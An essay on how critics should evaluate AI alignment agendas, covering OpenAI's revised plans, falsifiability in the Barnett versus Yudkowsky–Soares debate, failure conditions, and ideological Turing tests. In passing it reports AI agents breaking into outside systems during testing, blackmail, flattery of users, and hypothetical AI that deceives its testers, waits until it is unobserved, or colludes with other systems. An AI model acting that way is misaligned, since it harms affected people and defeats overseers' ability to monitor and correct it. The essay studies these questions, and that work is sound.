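| People can't judge the research well enough | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Success with today's models may not carry over | Applies, and OpenAI listed it | Applies to the GPT-5 test | Applies |
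| The plan has no date | Applies | Answered | Answered for the researcher, but not for alignment |

OpenAI also made a fix in response to evidence. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it further restricted its new model, Astra, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the lost computing power moved to other models, so the restriction mainly changed which models the company trained rather than how much it trained.

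On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines: graders shouldn't reward a model for exploiting its tests, and a monitor should be able to pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines don't cover a model's use inside or outside the company.

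The term "safety case" can easily mislead a critic here. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Six months later, OpenAI adopted the term for arguments about training. A critic who used the paper to complain that OpenAI's guidelines contain too little about deployment would be right about their content, but OpenAI had never claimed that they covered deployment.

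### Would it be better if the plan stayed the same?

An agenda that never changed would be worse. A company that still followed the 2022 plan exactly would be investing too little in interpretability, and one that kept its July 2026 training setup would risk another break-in. OpenAI said in both 2022 and 2023 that it expected to revise its approach, and Mowshowitz, who thought the core of the 2023 plan couldn't work, took hope from that statement.

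Proponents can reasonably answer a critic with "we have changed that" if they name the part that changed and the objection depended on it. The reply fails against the objection that an alignment researcher can also make AI more capable, because that objection still applies after every revision. Critics can't fault an agenda merely for being different from last year's. When the DeepMind interpretability team changed its goal, it told readers which goal it was dropping, so they could work out which criticisms no longer applied. OpenAI's readers had to compare its posts to find out what had changed.

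### Making changes visible

Numbered versions with a list of changes make that comparison easy. Anthropic numbers its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will require as its models become more dangerous. Readers who compared version 3.0, of February 2026, with earlier versions could see that it dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anyone who thought the change unwise could cite an earlier version to show that the pledge had existed.

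METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve frontier AI safety policies and noted that developers may update them as they learn more. One of them, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is now in its second version. When that version came out in April 2025, AiNews pointed out a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so critics could start examining the clause that day.

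OpenAI's alignment posts have dates but no version numbers, and the text can change without notice. The blogger dmm (2022) copied the summary of the 2022 plan when it appeared, and the copy opens with a sentence missing from the current summary, "Our approach to aligning AGI is empirical and iterative." The same idea appears further down the page, so nothing of substance is missing, but readers can tell only because someone kept a copy. Outsiders have begun to track such changes systematically. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks company policies, logged a change to the page of another OpenAI framework on 9 September and classed it as formatting, with no sentences added or removed.

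A date also helps critics when a company makes a promise outside any policy. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, and said this lived up to a White House accord it had also signed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz compared the agreements with the September pledge and concluded that they fell short. He still welcomed them, and hoped they were a first step towards what Altman had promised. He could make the comparison because Altman had promised a specific kind of access, not just "more outside scrutiny soon".

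### Aiming at what stays the same

Critics can also choose a target likely to outlast the next announcement. Casper and colleagues did this by focusing on problems with RLHF that they called fundamental. For OpenAI's plans, the most durable target is the assumption that people can check AI research more easily than they can produce it. OpenAI stated it in 2022 and relied on it in its 2023 plan, and in 2026 people at the company still "judge which ideas and results to pursue".

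Leike defended the assumption with examples from mathematics, sport, consumer products, ordinary jobs and academic research. Some mathematical problems are hard to solve but their solutions are quick to check, and his best example for alignment was a program that writes proofs for another program to verify. Mowshowitz agreed that such a program would be useful, but pointed out that it is far from a human-level researcher. He was less impressed by the evidence from academic research, where reviewers agreed on whether to accept a paper only 77% of the time. When two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so at least 11.5% of the verdicts were mistaken.

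He also argued that averages are misleading here. If checking is easy for 99% of tasks and hard for 1%, a deceptive system would do its damage in the 1%. Leike's side could answer that the plan is to align the AI before using it as a researcher, so it need not be deceptive. But then people have to check that it is aligned, which is one of the hard cases.

The 2026 figures make this objection more pressing. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek cautions, this ratio measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. But if researchers had to review all of it, and reviewing took a third as long as the agents' work, they would have no time left for anything else. Other AI systems could help with the reviewing, as OpenAI has proposed since 2022, but in that first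 plan Leike and his colleagues warned that this could amplify even subtle biases and weaknesses in the assistant.

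## What would show that an agenda has failed?

Critics can target an assumption that survives every revision of a plan, but the dispute cannot be settled if nobody can say what would show the assumption to be false. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accused the best-known pessimists about AI of never saying what would show their assumptions to be false. They were criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. Barnett had argued in 2023 that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic.

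The three critics run Mechanize, which builds environments where AI systems train on tasks. The company's stated long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work, so they stand to gain if people worry less about AI. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone had reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, said this made it hard to take their arguments in good faith. Barnett answered that he had voiced the same doubts in public since at least 2023, before he intended to start a company. Another reader pointed out that MIRI depends on donors who fear AI. Because both sides have such motives, there is good reason to want tests whose results don't depend on trusting anyone.

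The book makes a forecast rather than proposing an alignment agenda, but MIRI's current work rests on that forecast. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that in the early 2020s he had declared that technical alignment research would not finish in time, and that MIRI was mostly shifting to warning the world.

### The charge

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if companies train future AI systems much as they train present ones, the systems will end up with preferences very different from human ones. They also argue that once such systems are more powerful than people, the systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of training that predicts something about the systems people already have. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory that makes predictions only about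 superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of incident, including Anthropic's Claude blackmailing someone, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They write that these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and that every item on the list is a human vice, including Grok's, since Hitler was a real person. They add that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody.

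Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendliness because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would cast suspicion on anyone. A colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the staff, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. The comparison works because people know from long experience that colleagues rarely poison each other. There is no such record for AI systems powerful enough to succeed if they tried to harm people, so the two sides disagree about what to assume without one.

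They also disagree about how training works. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could shape a brain only through the genes, while training adjusts every weight in a network, so it is more like how a child learns. A child whose whole society condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. One commenter objected that developers don't use this fine control, but choose a simple scoring rule and see what results. Another said the number of adjustable weights doesn't matter, because many different goals fit the same training data. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place illustrates this, since training had adjusted all its weights. It also gives Barnett some support, because its developers could see the mistake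 as soon as they moved the coin.

### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky's main reason for discounting evidence from weaker systems is that the decisive test happens only once. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* quotes him as saying that people must get alignment right on the first attempt with a system at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure there kills everyone. S.K., who replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong, applied this to Barnett's evidence. S.K. argued that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model would gain nothing by trying, and the good behaviour of current models tells us little. A commenter described a worse case, in which an AI does not think of rebelling until it is sure that nobody is testing it and that it will win, so it would pass every test.

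Barnett and colleagues deny that a sharp line separates systems too weak to matter from systems too strong to stop. They say Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend some time in a similar position, when people can still notice problems and correct them. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which defends the one-attempt claim, quotes a related complaint from Christiano. He thought Yudkowsky often slid from "you have to get alignment right on the first critical try" to the much stronger claim that earlier experiments and failures can teach people nothing about alignment. Sam Marks added that systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it.

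The one-attempt claim explains why nobody can test the forecast itself, but not why the theory behind it should be untestable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't repair once it has left. Those engineers succeed because they rely on physics that has passed many tests on the ground. If Yudkowsky and Soares know enough about training to be nearly certain how it ends, they should also be able to make smaller, testable predictions, such as how often a correction that works on one model will fail on a more capable one.

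### Is the charge symmetric?

In an older argument about MIRI, a commenter argued that falsifiability is always relative to a rival view. Suppose two people agree that AI will become general, capable and able to act on its own, and disagree only about whether it then kills everyone. Nothing that happens beforehand can favour either of them, so the optimist's forecast is as unfalsifiable for now as the pessimist's. The commenter was annoyed because, as he saw it, most people had first denied that such AI was coming, given this up as the evidence mounted, and then complained that the rest of the pessimists' view couldn't be tested.

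Someone answered with an example, the claim that Jesus will return. If he returns tomorrow, the people who denied it are refuted, but if he doesn't, the believers can go on waiting. The first commenter replied that each day without his return should still make the believers a little less sure.

Suppose a theory gives disaster a 10% chance in each year, and someone starts out 50% confident in it. After ten years without a disaster they should be about 26% confident, and after twenty about 11%. Each quiet year is weak evidence against the theory, but the evidence adds up. This calculation doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's view, because he expects disaster when AI becomes powerful enough, so quiet years with weaker systems hardly count against it. His view is consistent, but he has to say how powerful is enough before anyone can tell which years should count.

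Barnett and colleagues also don't say what would make them give up their confidence in gradual correction. Their "human drives" theory is hard to disprove, since almost anything an AI does will resemble something that some person has done. S.K. offered a counterexample, a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and got its users to post about them online. If that counts as human, Barnett and colleagues should say what wouldn't. The "alien drives" theory has the same problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, one side could attribute it to alien drives and the other to the human habit of cheating.

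### Untestable does not mean false

If people can't test the claim that AI will kill everyone, they can't test its denial either, so untestability isn't evidence against one more than the other. Barnett and colleagues would probably accept this, since they conclude that the forecast is implausible without evidence. One commenter described the problem better when he said that people should be suspicious of a practically untestable claim made with high confidence.

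Yudkowsky has defended such confidence by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. His defenders gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute, which will almost certainly have decayed after an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. That is correct, but physicists know the half-life because they have watched huge numbers of these atoms. Critics offered an asteroid as a better comparison. An astronomer who expects one to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can predict where it will be in the sky next week.

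Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar objection to putting a percentage on extinction. During the pandemic, researchers could feed hospital data into COVID models and compare the results with actual deaths. No such model leads from a laboratory finding about deceptive AI to a "15% chance of extinction". This is a fair objection to precise figures, but it applies to low ones too. In 2024 Barnett put the chance of extinction from AI at under 20%, while several people at MIRI put it at more than 80%, and neither he nor they had a tested model.

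### Which safety agendas say what would end them?

People who work on AI safety often ask companies what result would make them stop. Few have said what result would make them abandon their own agendas, though several have set something close to a failure condition.

| Who | What could fail | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Amodei, on interpretability | Tools that reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Agreed meanings for "reliably" and "most", and a judge |
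| OpenAI's Superalignment team | A solution within four years | A consequence; the company closed the team first |
| DeepMind's interpretability team | Each project, on its proxy task and time limit | A result that would count against the agenda as a whole |
| The Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Each proposed method, if someone finds a counterexample | A point at which failed methods count against the agenda |

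ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge describes a practice that lets ARC reject a method for aligning superhuman systems before anyone has built such a system. One person, the builder, proposes a way to train an AI system. Another, the breaker, looks for a plausible case, however unlikely, in which the method would fail.

In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. People want to know whether the diamond is there, even if a thief has tampered with the cameras. The builder suggests training a program to answer questions from what the AI system knows, on cases where people are sure of the answers. The breaker points out that the program might instead learn to say whatever a person watching the cameras would believe. It would answer every training question correctly and fail only when the cameras mislead people,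 which is when they need it. The builder has to change the method or drop it.

A breaker who fails to find a counterexample hasn't shown that the method is safe, and the people who decide what is plausible are usually the builder's colleagues. The larger gap is that the builder can always try another method. Twenty broken proposals might mean that the problem is impossible or that the twenty-first will work, and ARC can't tell which from the game. A limit on how long the team could postpone its hardest questions would have addressed much of Matolcsi's complaint.

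### Why a milestone must be able to fail

Whether a milestone gives a group a failure condition depends on whether a bad agenda could also reach it, though some groups think having a milestone is enough. Suppose someone gives the forecast auditors' agenda a 0.4 chance of working and thinks that, if it works, they have a 0.8 chance of meeting their next milestone.

If the agenda doesn't work, the chance of meeting the milestone might be 0.3. The group might have promised, say, that agents will announce harmful effects on kinds of task they have never seen. When they miss the milestone, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the agenda works:

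(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.08 ÷ 0.50 = 0.16

Suppose the researchers had promised only that forecasts would score better than last year's. A bigger model and more data would probably achieve this anyway, so the chance of success would be perhaps 0.7 even if the agenda didn't work.

| Chance of meeting the milestone if the agenda doesn't work | Belief after a miss | Belief after a success |
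|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

A success on the easy milestone hardly changes anything, although the group can celebrate it in the same words. If the results are independent, they would have to miss three such milestones in a row to lose as much credibility as they would by missing the demanding one once. (Meehl's corroboration index rewards risky predictions for a similar reason.)

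The group can also spoil a good milestone by deciding afterwards what counts as meeting it. If it relabels half of all misses on the demanding milestone as successes, it will report success 90% of the time if the agenda works and 65% of the time if it doesn't. A reported success should then raise the estimate from 0.4 to only 0.48, but donors who don't know about the relabelling will still raise it to 0.64.

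In each row of the table, the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average to the starting estimate. For the demanding milestone, success and failure each have a probability of 0.5, and the average of 0.64 and 0.16 is 0.4. A test that could raise someone's confidence must therefore also be able to lower it. One commenter used this to argue against MIRI's defenders that if what MIRI's researchers saw made them more pessimistic, something else they might have seen would have made them more hopeful. Likewise, Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning a huge update against alignment, so he should have been relieved if AI had advanced by methods that people can read. But he seems to have explained the significance of the evidence mostly after it arrived, which is what Barnett and colleagues object to.

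### Writing a failure condition

A usable failure condition states a claim, an observation that would count against it, a date, who will judge, and what the group will do differently. The forecast auditors' first attempt might read, "If forecasts turn out not to help, we will reconsider our approach." Nobody could ever catch them breaking that promise. A better version would fill in each part:

| Part | The forecast auditors' condition |
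|---|---|
| Claim | Agents trained on day-ahead forecasts announce the harm they are about to do, and more capable agents do so as well |
| Observation | Testers collect 100 cases in which an agent does harm on unfamiliar tasks, and the agent announced it in fewer than 80. They repeat the test on the next, more capable agent |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Outside testers, who choose the tasks, keep them secret until the test, and earn the same whatever the result |
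| What changes | The group tells companies to stop releasing agents on the strength of a forecast audit, and spends no more than a quarter of its budget on the method |

Luck can decide a test with too few cases. Suppose the testers collected only 20 cases and required 16 announcements. An agent that announces 70% of its harmful effects would pass about 24% of the time. With 100 cases and the same 80% pass mark, it would pass about 2% of the time. An agent that announces 85% would fail the smaller test about 17% of the time and the larger one about 7%.

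The group also has to decide in advance which excuses it will accept because, as Duhem pointed out, it can always blame a failed test on some added assumption. The forecast auditors could agree to repeat the test once if somebody updated the agent halfway through, or if the testers couldn't recognise a harmful effect even when a forecast described it plainly. Any other failure would count against the agenda.

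Researchers should also distinguish a failed test from one that never took place. If their funding runs out in 2027 before the test, nobody will have learned whether agents can forecast harm, and critics shouldn't say the agenda failed. OpenAI's Superalignment team also ended before its agenda had been tested.

Groups will probably find the last row of the table hardest to write, because people's jobs depend on it. Yudkowsky said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, partly, as he understood it, so that he would have enough savings to feel free to change his mind. Few researchers have such donors, but a funder could promise a team six months' pay if it reports that its own agenda has failed, which would give the team less reason to dismiss the test as unfair.

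### Theory, and systems that do not exist yet

Theoretical research may go for years without producing anything to test, but theorists' claims about their progress can fail. When Wentworth estimated that the core of his theory was 80% complete, he could have added that he would lower the figure if he had not dealt with finite distances within a year. A year later, his readers would have known that this part was harder than he had expected.

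A theorist who promises only to prove some theorems has set an easy milestone, because a good mathematician can nearly always find something to prove. A critic could choose the theorem instead, or the theorist could name a task that the theory must help with. ARC gave a good example of such a task more recently, when it said it expects to be able to predict how much worse a chess program does after losing its queen. If ARC can't do this by a deadline it has set, it will have learned something about the theory without building anything dangerous.

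When a claim is about AI systems that don't exist yet, the test for it should be tied to a capability rather than a calendar date. Nobody knows when an AI will be able to run a company, so a condition that expires in 2028 may lapse before it applies. Proponents can write, for example, "When an agent can do a month of a programmer's work unaided, we will run this test, and no company should rely on our method for such agents until we have." Somebody outside the group should judge when agents have reached that level, because a group that fears the test will find reasons to say they haven't.

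People can also bet, but someone who expects either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters would gain nothing by winning an ordinary bet. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, two people worked on a bet that avoids this problem. The doubter pays $1,000 now, and if the world has not been transformed by the end of 2034, the other person pays back $2,000, scaled up by the growth of the stock market. Taking the $1,000 makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of transformation by then is more than about half. They had not agreed on final terms, and the bet would show only who was right about timing, since the payments are the same for extinction and abundance.

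A test of the actual disagreement would have to compare models over time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect corrections that work on weak systems to fail on powerful ones, while Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and repair problems as they appear. Suppose developers record every correction they make to one model, and outsiders check whether each still works on the next few, more capable models. The result is "trouble" if old faults return in forms the developers' usual tests miss, and "quiet" otherwise. Suppose also that both sides agree the chance of trouble is 0.5 if the pessimists are right and 0.1 if they are wrong. A quiet result would lower a pessimist's confidence from 0.9 only to about 0.83, because an AI that is waiting for its chance would also produce a quiet result. Trouble would raise a sceptic's belief in the pessimists' view from 0.1 to about 0.36.

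## How can a critic show that they have understood an agenda?

Barnett and Yudkowsky could agree on a test like that only if each could say what the other's theory predicts. They and their allies have had trouble with this before. When Soares tried to state Barnett's argument about GPT-4, he dropped his first attempt and came close only on his second. But he made his attempts in public and let Barnett judge them. Most critics only assert that they have understood, and readers have to trust them.

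Critics can offer better evidence that they have understood an agenda by answering a steelman, taking an ideological Turing test, following Rapoport's rules, or getting a proponent to approve their summary before the critique appears.

### What each practice proves

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman, another economist, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested measuring this. He would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian. (In Alan Turing's original test, a computer tries to pass as a human.)

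Caplan also wrote that a position is less likely to be right if people who can explain it correctly still reject it. Lawrence Chan studied at Russell's centre but mostly sided with Yudkowsky, which by that reasoning counts slightly against assistance games. Caplan admitted that the criterion works less well for highly idiosyncratic views, and many alignment agendas are idiosyncratic.

Rapoport's rules are about how to write the critique. The Marginalian (2014) reprints them from a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who credits the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Before writing a word of criticism, the critic should:

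1. restate the target's position so well that the target would thank them and envy the wording;
2. say where they agree with the target, above all on points that many people dispute;
3. mention anything they have learned from the target.

According to the wiki page *Rapoport's Rules*, the rules are also meant to stop criticism from backfiring. But critics usually imagine the target's thanks instead of asking the target, so they can sincerely follow every rule and still get the position wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that writers in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow the rule about restating the position, and that doing so may often not be worth the effort. He still finds it very valuable when they do, because it saves time for readers who want a quick impression of a debate.

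A critic who seeks approval sends the summary to a proponent and asks whether it is right.

| Practice | Who judges | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelman | The critic | The critic can build a good argument near the original | Whether anybody holds it |
| Ideological Turing test | People who hold the view | The critic can sound like one of them | Whether the critic knows what a particular researcher thinks |
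| Rapoport's rules | Usually nobody | The critic took care and was polite | Whether the restatement is accurate |
| Approved summary | A named proponent | That person accepted this wording on this date | Whether colleagues accept it, and whether the critique sticks to it |

### How a steelman becomes a strawman

Suppose a critic thinks the invented forecast auditors would be naive to rely on people to read the forecasts. The critic generously assumes that the group means to use other AI systems instead, then shows that those systems could collude with the agent. But the group chose human readers because it feared collusion, so the critic has refuted a plan that the group had already rejected.

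A critic who replaces an agenda with their own improved version and criticizes that instead is attacking a strawman by Walton and Macagno's requirements, even if the critic thinks the new version is stronger. Whether it is stronger depends on the assumptions used to judge it. Critics tend to improve a view by making it fit their own picture of AI, and an agenda's most important claims are often the ones that don't fit.

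Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, complained in 2017 that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison". A critic who steelmans an agenda can avoid this problem by saying, "Nobody in the group has proposed this, but here is the version I find most plausible."

### Should critics steelman at all?

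Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that steelmanning is useful for thinking up new arguments but shouldn't be a standard part of most disagreements. Bensinger, who defended MIRI's record against Barnett, treats what someone believes as a question of fact. In his view, a critic who replaces a mistaken belief with a better one makes the mistake harder to notice and the person's actions harder to understand. He would rather people try to pass each other's ideological Turing test, which they can do without imitating each other's jargon, and look for cruxes, the points that would change someone's mind.

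He is more critical of "charity", because people use the word to mean both being friendly and being accurate. If a critic draws an absurd conclusion from a claim, the proponent can also evade the criticism by calling the critic uncharitable, without ever saying what the claim was supposed to mean, which makes a motte-and-bailey easier to maintain.

The best argument against requiring critics to pass an ideological Turing test comes from Davis (2024), *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. Zack Davis usually wants to know about the world, and the test measures only how well he knows somebody's beliefs about it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't much mind because his time is limited. He also doesn't want his own critics to have to pass the test before they speak, because he would hear about fewer of his mistakes.

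Davis thinks people who care about the truth will naturally fix flawed arguments. If a faulty objection would expose a real weakness once repaired, he wants to repair it and learn from it. Programmers often do this when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. He concedes that some people who believe they are steelmanning produce worse arguments than the originals, and he would ask them to pass the test first. But he thinks needing to ask is a sign that something has gone wrong.

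Davis and Bensinger are answering different questions. If a funder asks whether a particular group's plan will work, the critic needs to understand the plan the group is actually following, because that is what the money will pay for. The critic also has to look for better versions if the funder asks whether any plan of this kind could work. Some objections need neither kind of understanding. A stranger who finds an arithmetical error in the forecast auditors' results should report it, even if they don't know why anyone audits forecasts.

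A commenter under Bensinger's post gave an example that favours steelmanning. He had argued for more than an hour with a religious person about whether free will is compatible with a predictable world. The other person eventually said he already agreed in some sense, because God knows the future and people still choose freely, and that he had objected only to misleading wording. If the religious person had restated the argument in his own terms earlier, they would have found their common ground and could have spent the hour on their other differences.

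### Can people pass an ideological Turing test?

Psychologists tried something similar long before Caplan named it. Econlib describes a 1972 experiment in which Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who were hawks or doves about the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. A second group of hawks and doves then judged the statements meant to represent their own side. Hawks and doves alike rejected more of these statements when someone from the other side had written them.

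Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a larger version in Britain. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of the debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know who had written what, said how strongly they agreed with each of 60 reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings that people gave to reasons for their own side:

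| Reasons | Written by people on that side | Written by opponents |
|---|---|---|
| For vaccination | 5.96 | 5.21 |
| Against vaccination | 5.57 | 5.00 |
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 |

An imitation passed if its rating was at least as high as the average for genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. About 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Brand and colleagues concluded that people on both sides understood each other well, but left open whether these pass rates show surprising success or surprising failure. In every row of the table, people agreed slightly less with imitations than with genuine reasons, as the hawks and doves did in 1972.

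The pass rates also depend on the threshold for passing. The average rating for genuine reasons against veganism rounds to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation could pass without convincing anyone. When Brand and colleagues required people to agree outright, only 32% of the vegans' imitations passed. That threshold was unfair too, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about the genuine reasons for their own side. The researchers had also cleaned up the texts, which nobody does for a critic of an alignment agenda. Where someone had written that opponents of vaccination were "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, the researchers removed the insult and put the reason in the first person.

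Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study that asked 902 people to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. The party was assigned at random, so about half of them were lying, and writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 people each read 16 of the statements and were paid for spotting the fakes. They did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. But one computer model got about 70% right, so the fakes did differ from the genuine statements in ways that readers missed. The results therefore depended on the readers' skill as well as the writers', and a critic who fools careless judges has given little evidence of understanding.

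Another recent study was less encouraging. In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) paid supporters and opponents of Barack Obama's health care law to describe the most common arguments on each side. According to Experimental History, they imitated their opponents badly. The topic or the task may explain why the results differed.

People hear about vaccines and political parties constantly, so they can pick up the usual reasons for a view without trying to understand the people who hold it. But most people have never heard the usual reasons for studying natural abstractions. Brand and colleagues also found no evidence that people who said they spent more time reading about a topic, or discussing it with opponents, did better, so a critic can't show understanding by pointing to years spent in the debate.

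If an agenda has enough followers, they could run Caplan's test properly. For example, five forecast auditors and one critic could each write a page answering the same questions, including what would make them give up the agenda, and twelve other auditors could each pick the page they think is the critic's. If the judges guessed at random, the critic would get two votes on average and five or more only about 4% of the time. But if each judge had an even chance of recognising the critic's page, the critic would get four votes or fewer about 19% of the time. Few agendas have seventeen people to spare for such a rough measurement, and it wouldn't show what any one of them thinks.

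### Summaries that proponents corrected

Alignment researchers have more often tried the fourth practice, usually by publishing a summary and waiting for corrections. In 2019 Evan Hubinger wrote an account of why Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI, thought interpretability could make AI safer. Hubinger had discussed it with Olah at length, but warned that it was still his own interpretation. Olah replied that it was pretty accurate, but that the ideas came from a wider group of researchers. For instance, a colleague had coined the term "microscope AI" for learning what a system knows without letting it act.

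Hubinger's account gave people outside Olah's circle a statement of the case for interpretability that they could discuss. Olah's approval didn't show that the case was sound. For example, his hope that a network's concepts would become clearer as it grew more capable, at least up to a point, was still speculation.

Alex Flint wrote his summary of the agenda at Russell's centre after attending its annual workshop. He noted that CIRL was only one approach to assistance games and not the whole agenda. Rohin Shah commented that assistance games weren't all of the centre's work either, since people there also studied situations with several humans or several AI systems. He added that CIRL mattered as a general framework and that the algorithm in the 2016 paper was just an example. Flint agreed to clarify the text.

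They still disagreed about Flint's criticism that the agenda assumes people have objectives, as an idealised agent does. Flint asked how a machine could help a rainforest, whose plants and animals compete with one another and share no goal. Shah answered that helping something makes sense only if it is trying to do something, and that a tree, for instance, tries to take in water and produce seeds. He conceded that a plan to build CIRL literally would deserve the criticism, because CIRL assumes that a person's preferences never change. But he thought the work could probably do without the strict assumption about agents, and Flint found this plausible and encouraging.

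Flint's readers saw his summary and criticism before anyone at the centre had publicly corrected either. Shah agreed with much of the criticism as it applied to CIRL, and Flint might have aimed it specifically at CIRL if he had sent Shah the summary first.

### When opponents write together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree carry out a study or write a text together. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group were experts on the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

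Over eight weeks the participants discussed their reasons and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. Answering one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Yet each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

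The two groups disagreed less about the longer term. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and counted a severe loss of population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. A critic who attacked the sceptics for thinking that AI will always be harmless would therefore be attacking a strawman. The groups were small and everyone in them had agreed to take part, so the figures don't show what sceptics in general believe.

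*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint text by five writers who had worked on two well-known and seemingly opposite accounts of AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and quickly become superhuman. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. The five agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. They also agree that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

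The "normal technology" side has accepted how powerful a superhuman machine would be, so its critics have to argue that such a machine is coming soon, which is the main question the joint text left unsettled.

### A procedure for critics

These cases suggest how someone might write a critique of the forecast auditors.

1. Quote dated claims. The critic collects what the group has said its work will achieve, with the date and the surrounding sentences, and notes who said it. A claim in a funding appeal belongs on the list as much as one in a paper.
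2. Write the summary. In a page or less, the critic sets out the danger that the group fears, its assumptions about how developers will build AI, its method, how much it expects the method to achieve, and any failure condition. Each sentence carries a number and rests on a quotation, or the critic marks it as a guess.
3. Ask two or more proponents. The critic sends them the summary without the objections, because someone who has seen an objection may restate the claim to avoid it. They mark each sentence as right, wrong or somebody else's view, and add anything important that is missing.
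4. Record what they dispute. If a proponent rejects a sentence, the critic prints it beside the proponent's wording and the quotation it came from.
5. Label the version under attack. For instance: "This criticises the claim, made in March 2026 and confirmed by two members in June, that forecasts will reveal most harmful plans by superhuman agents." If the critic also answers a steelman, it gets its own label, saying that nobody in the group has proposed it.
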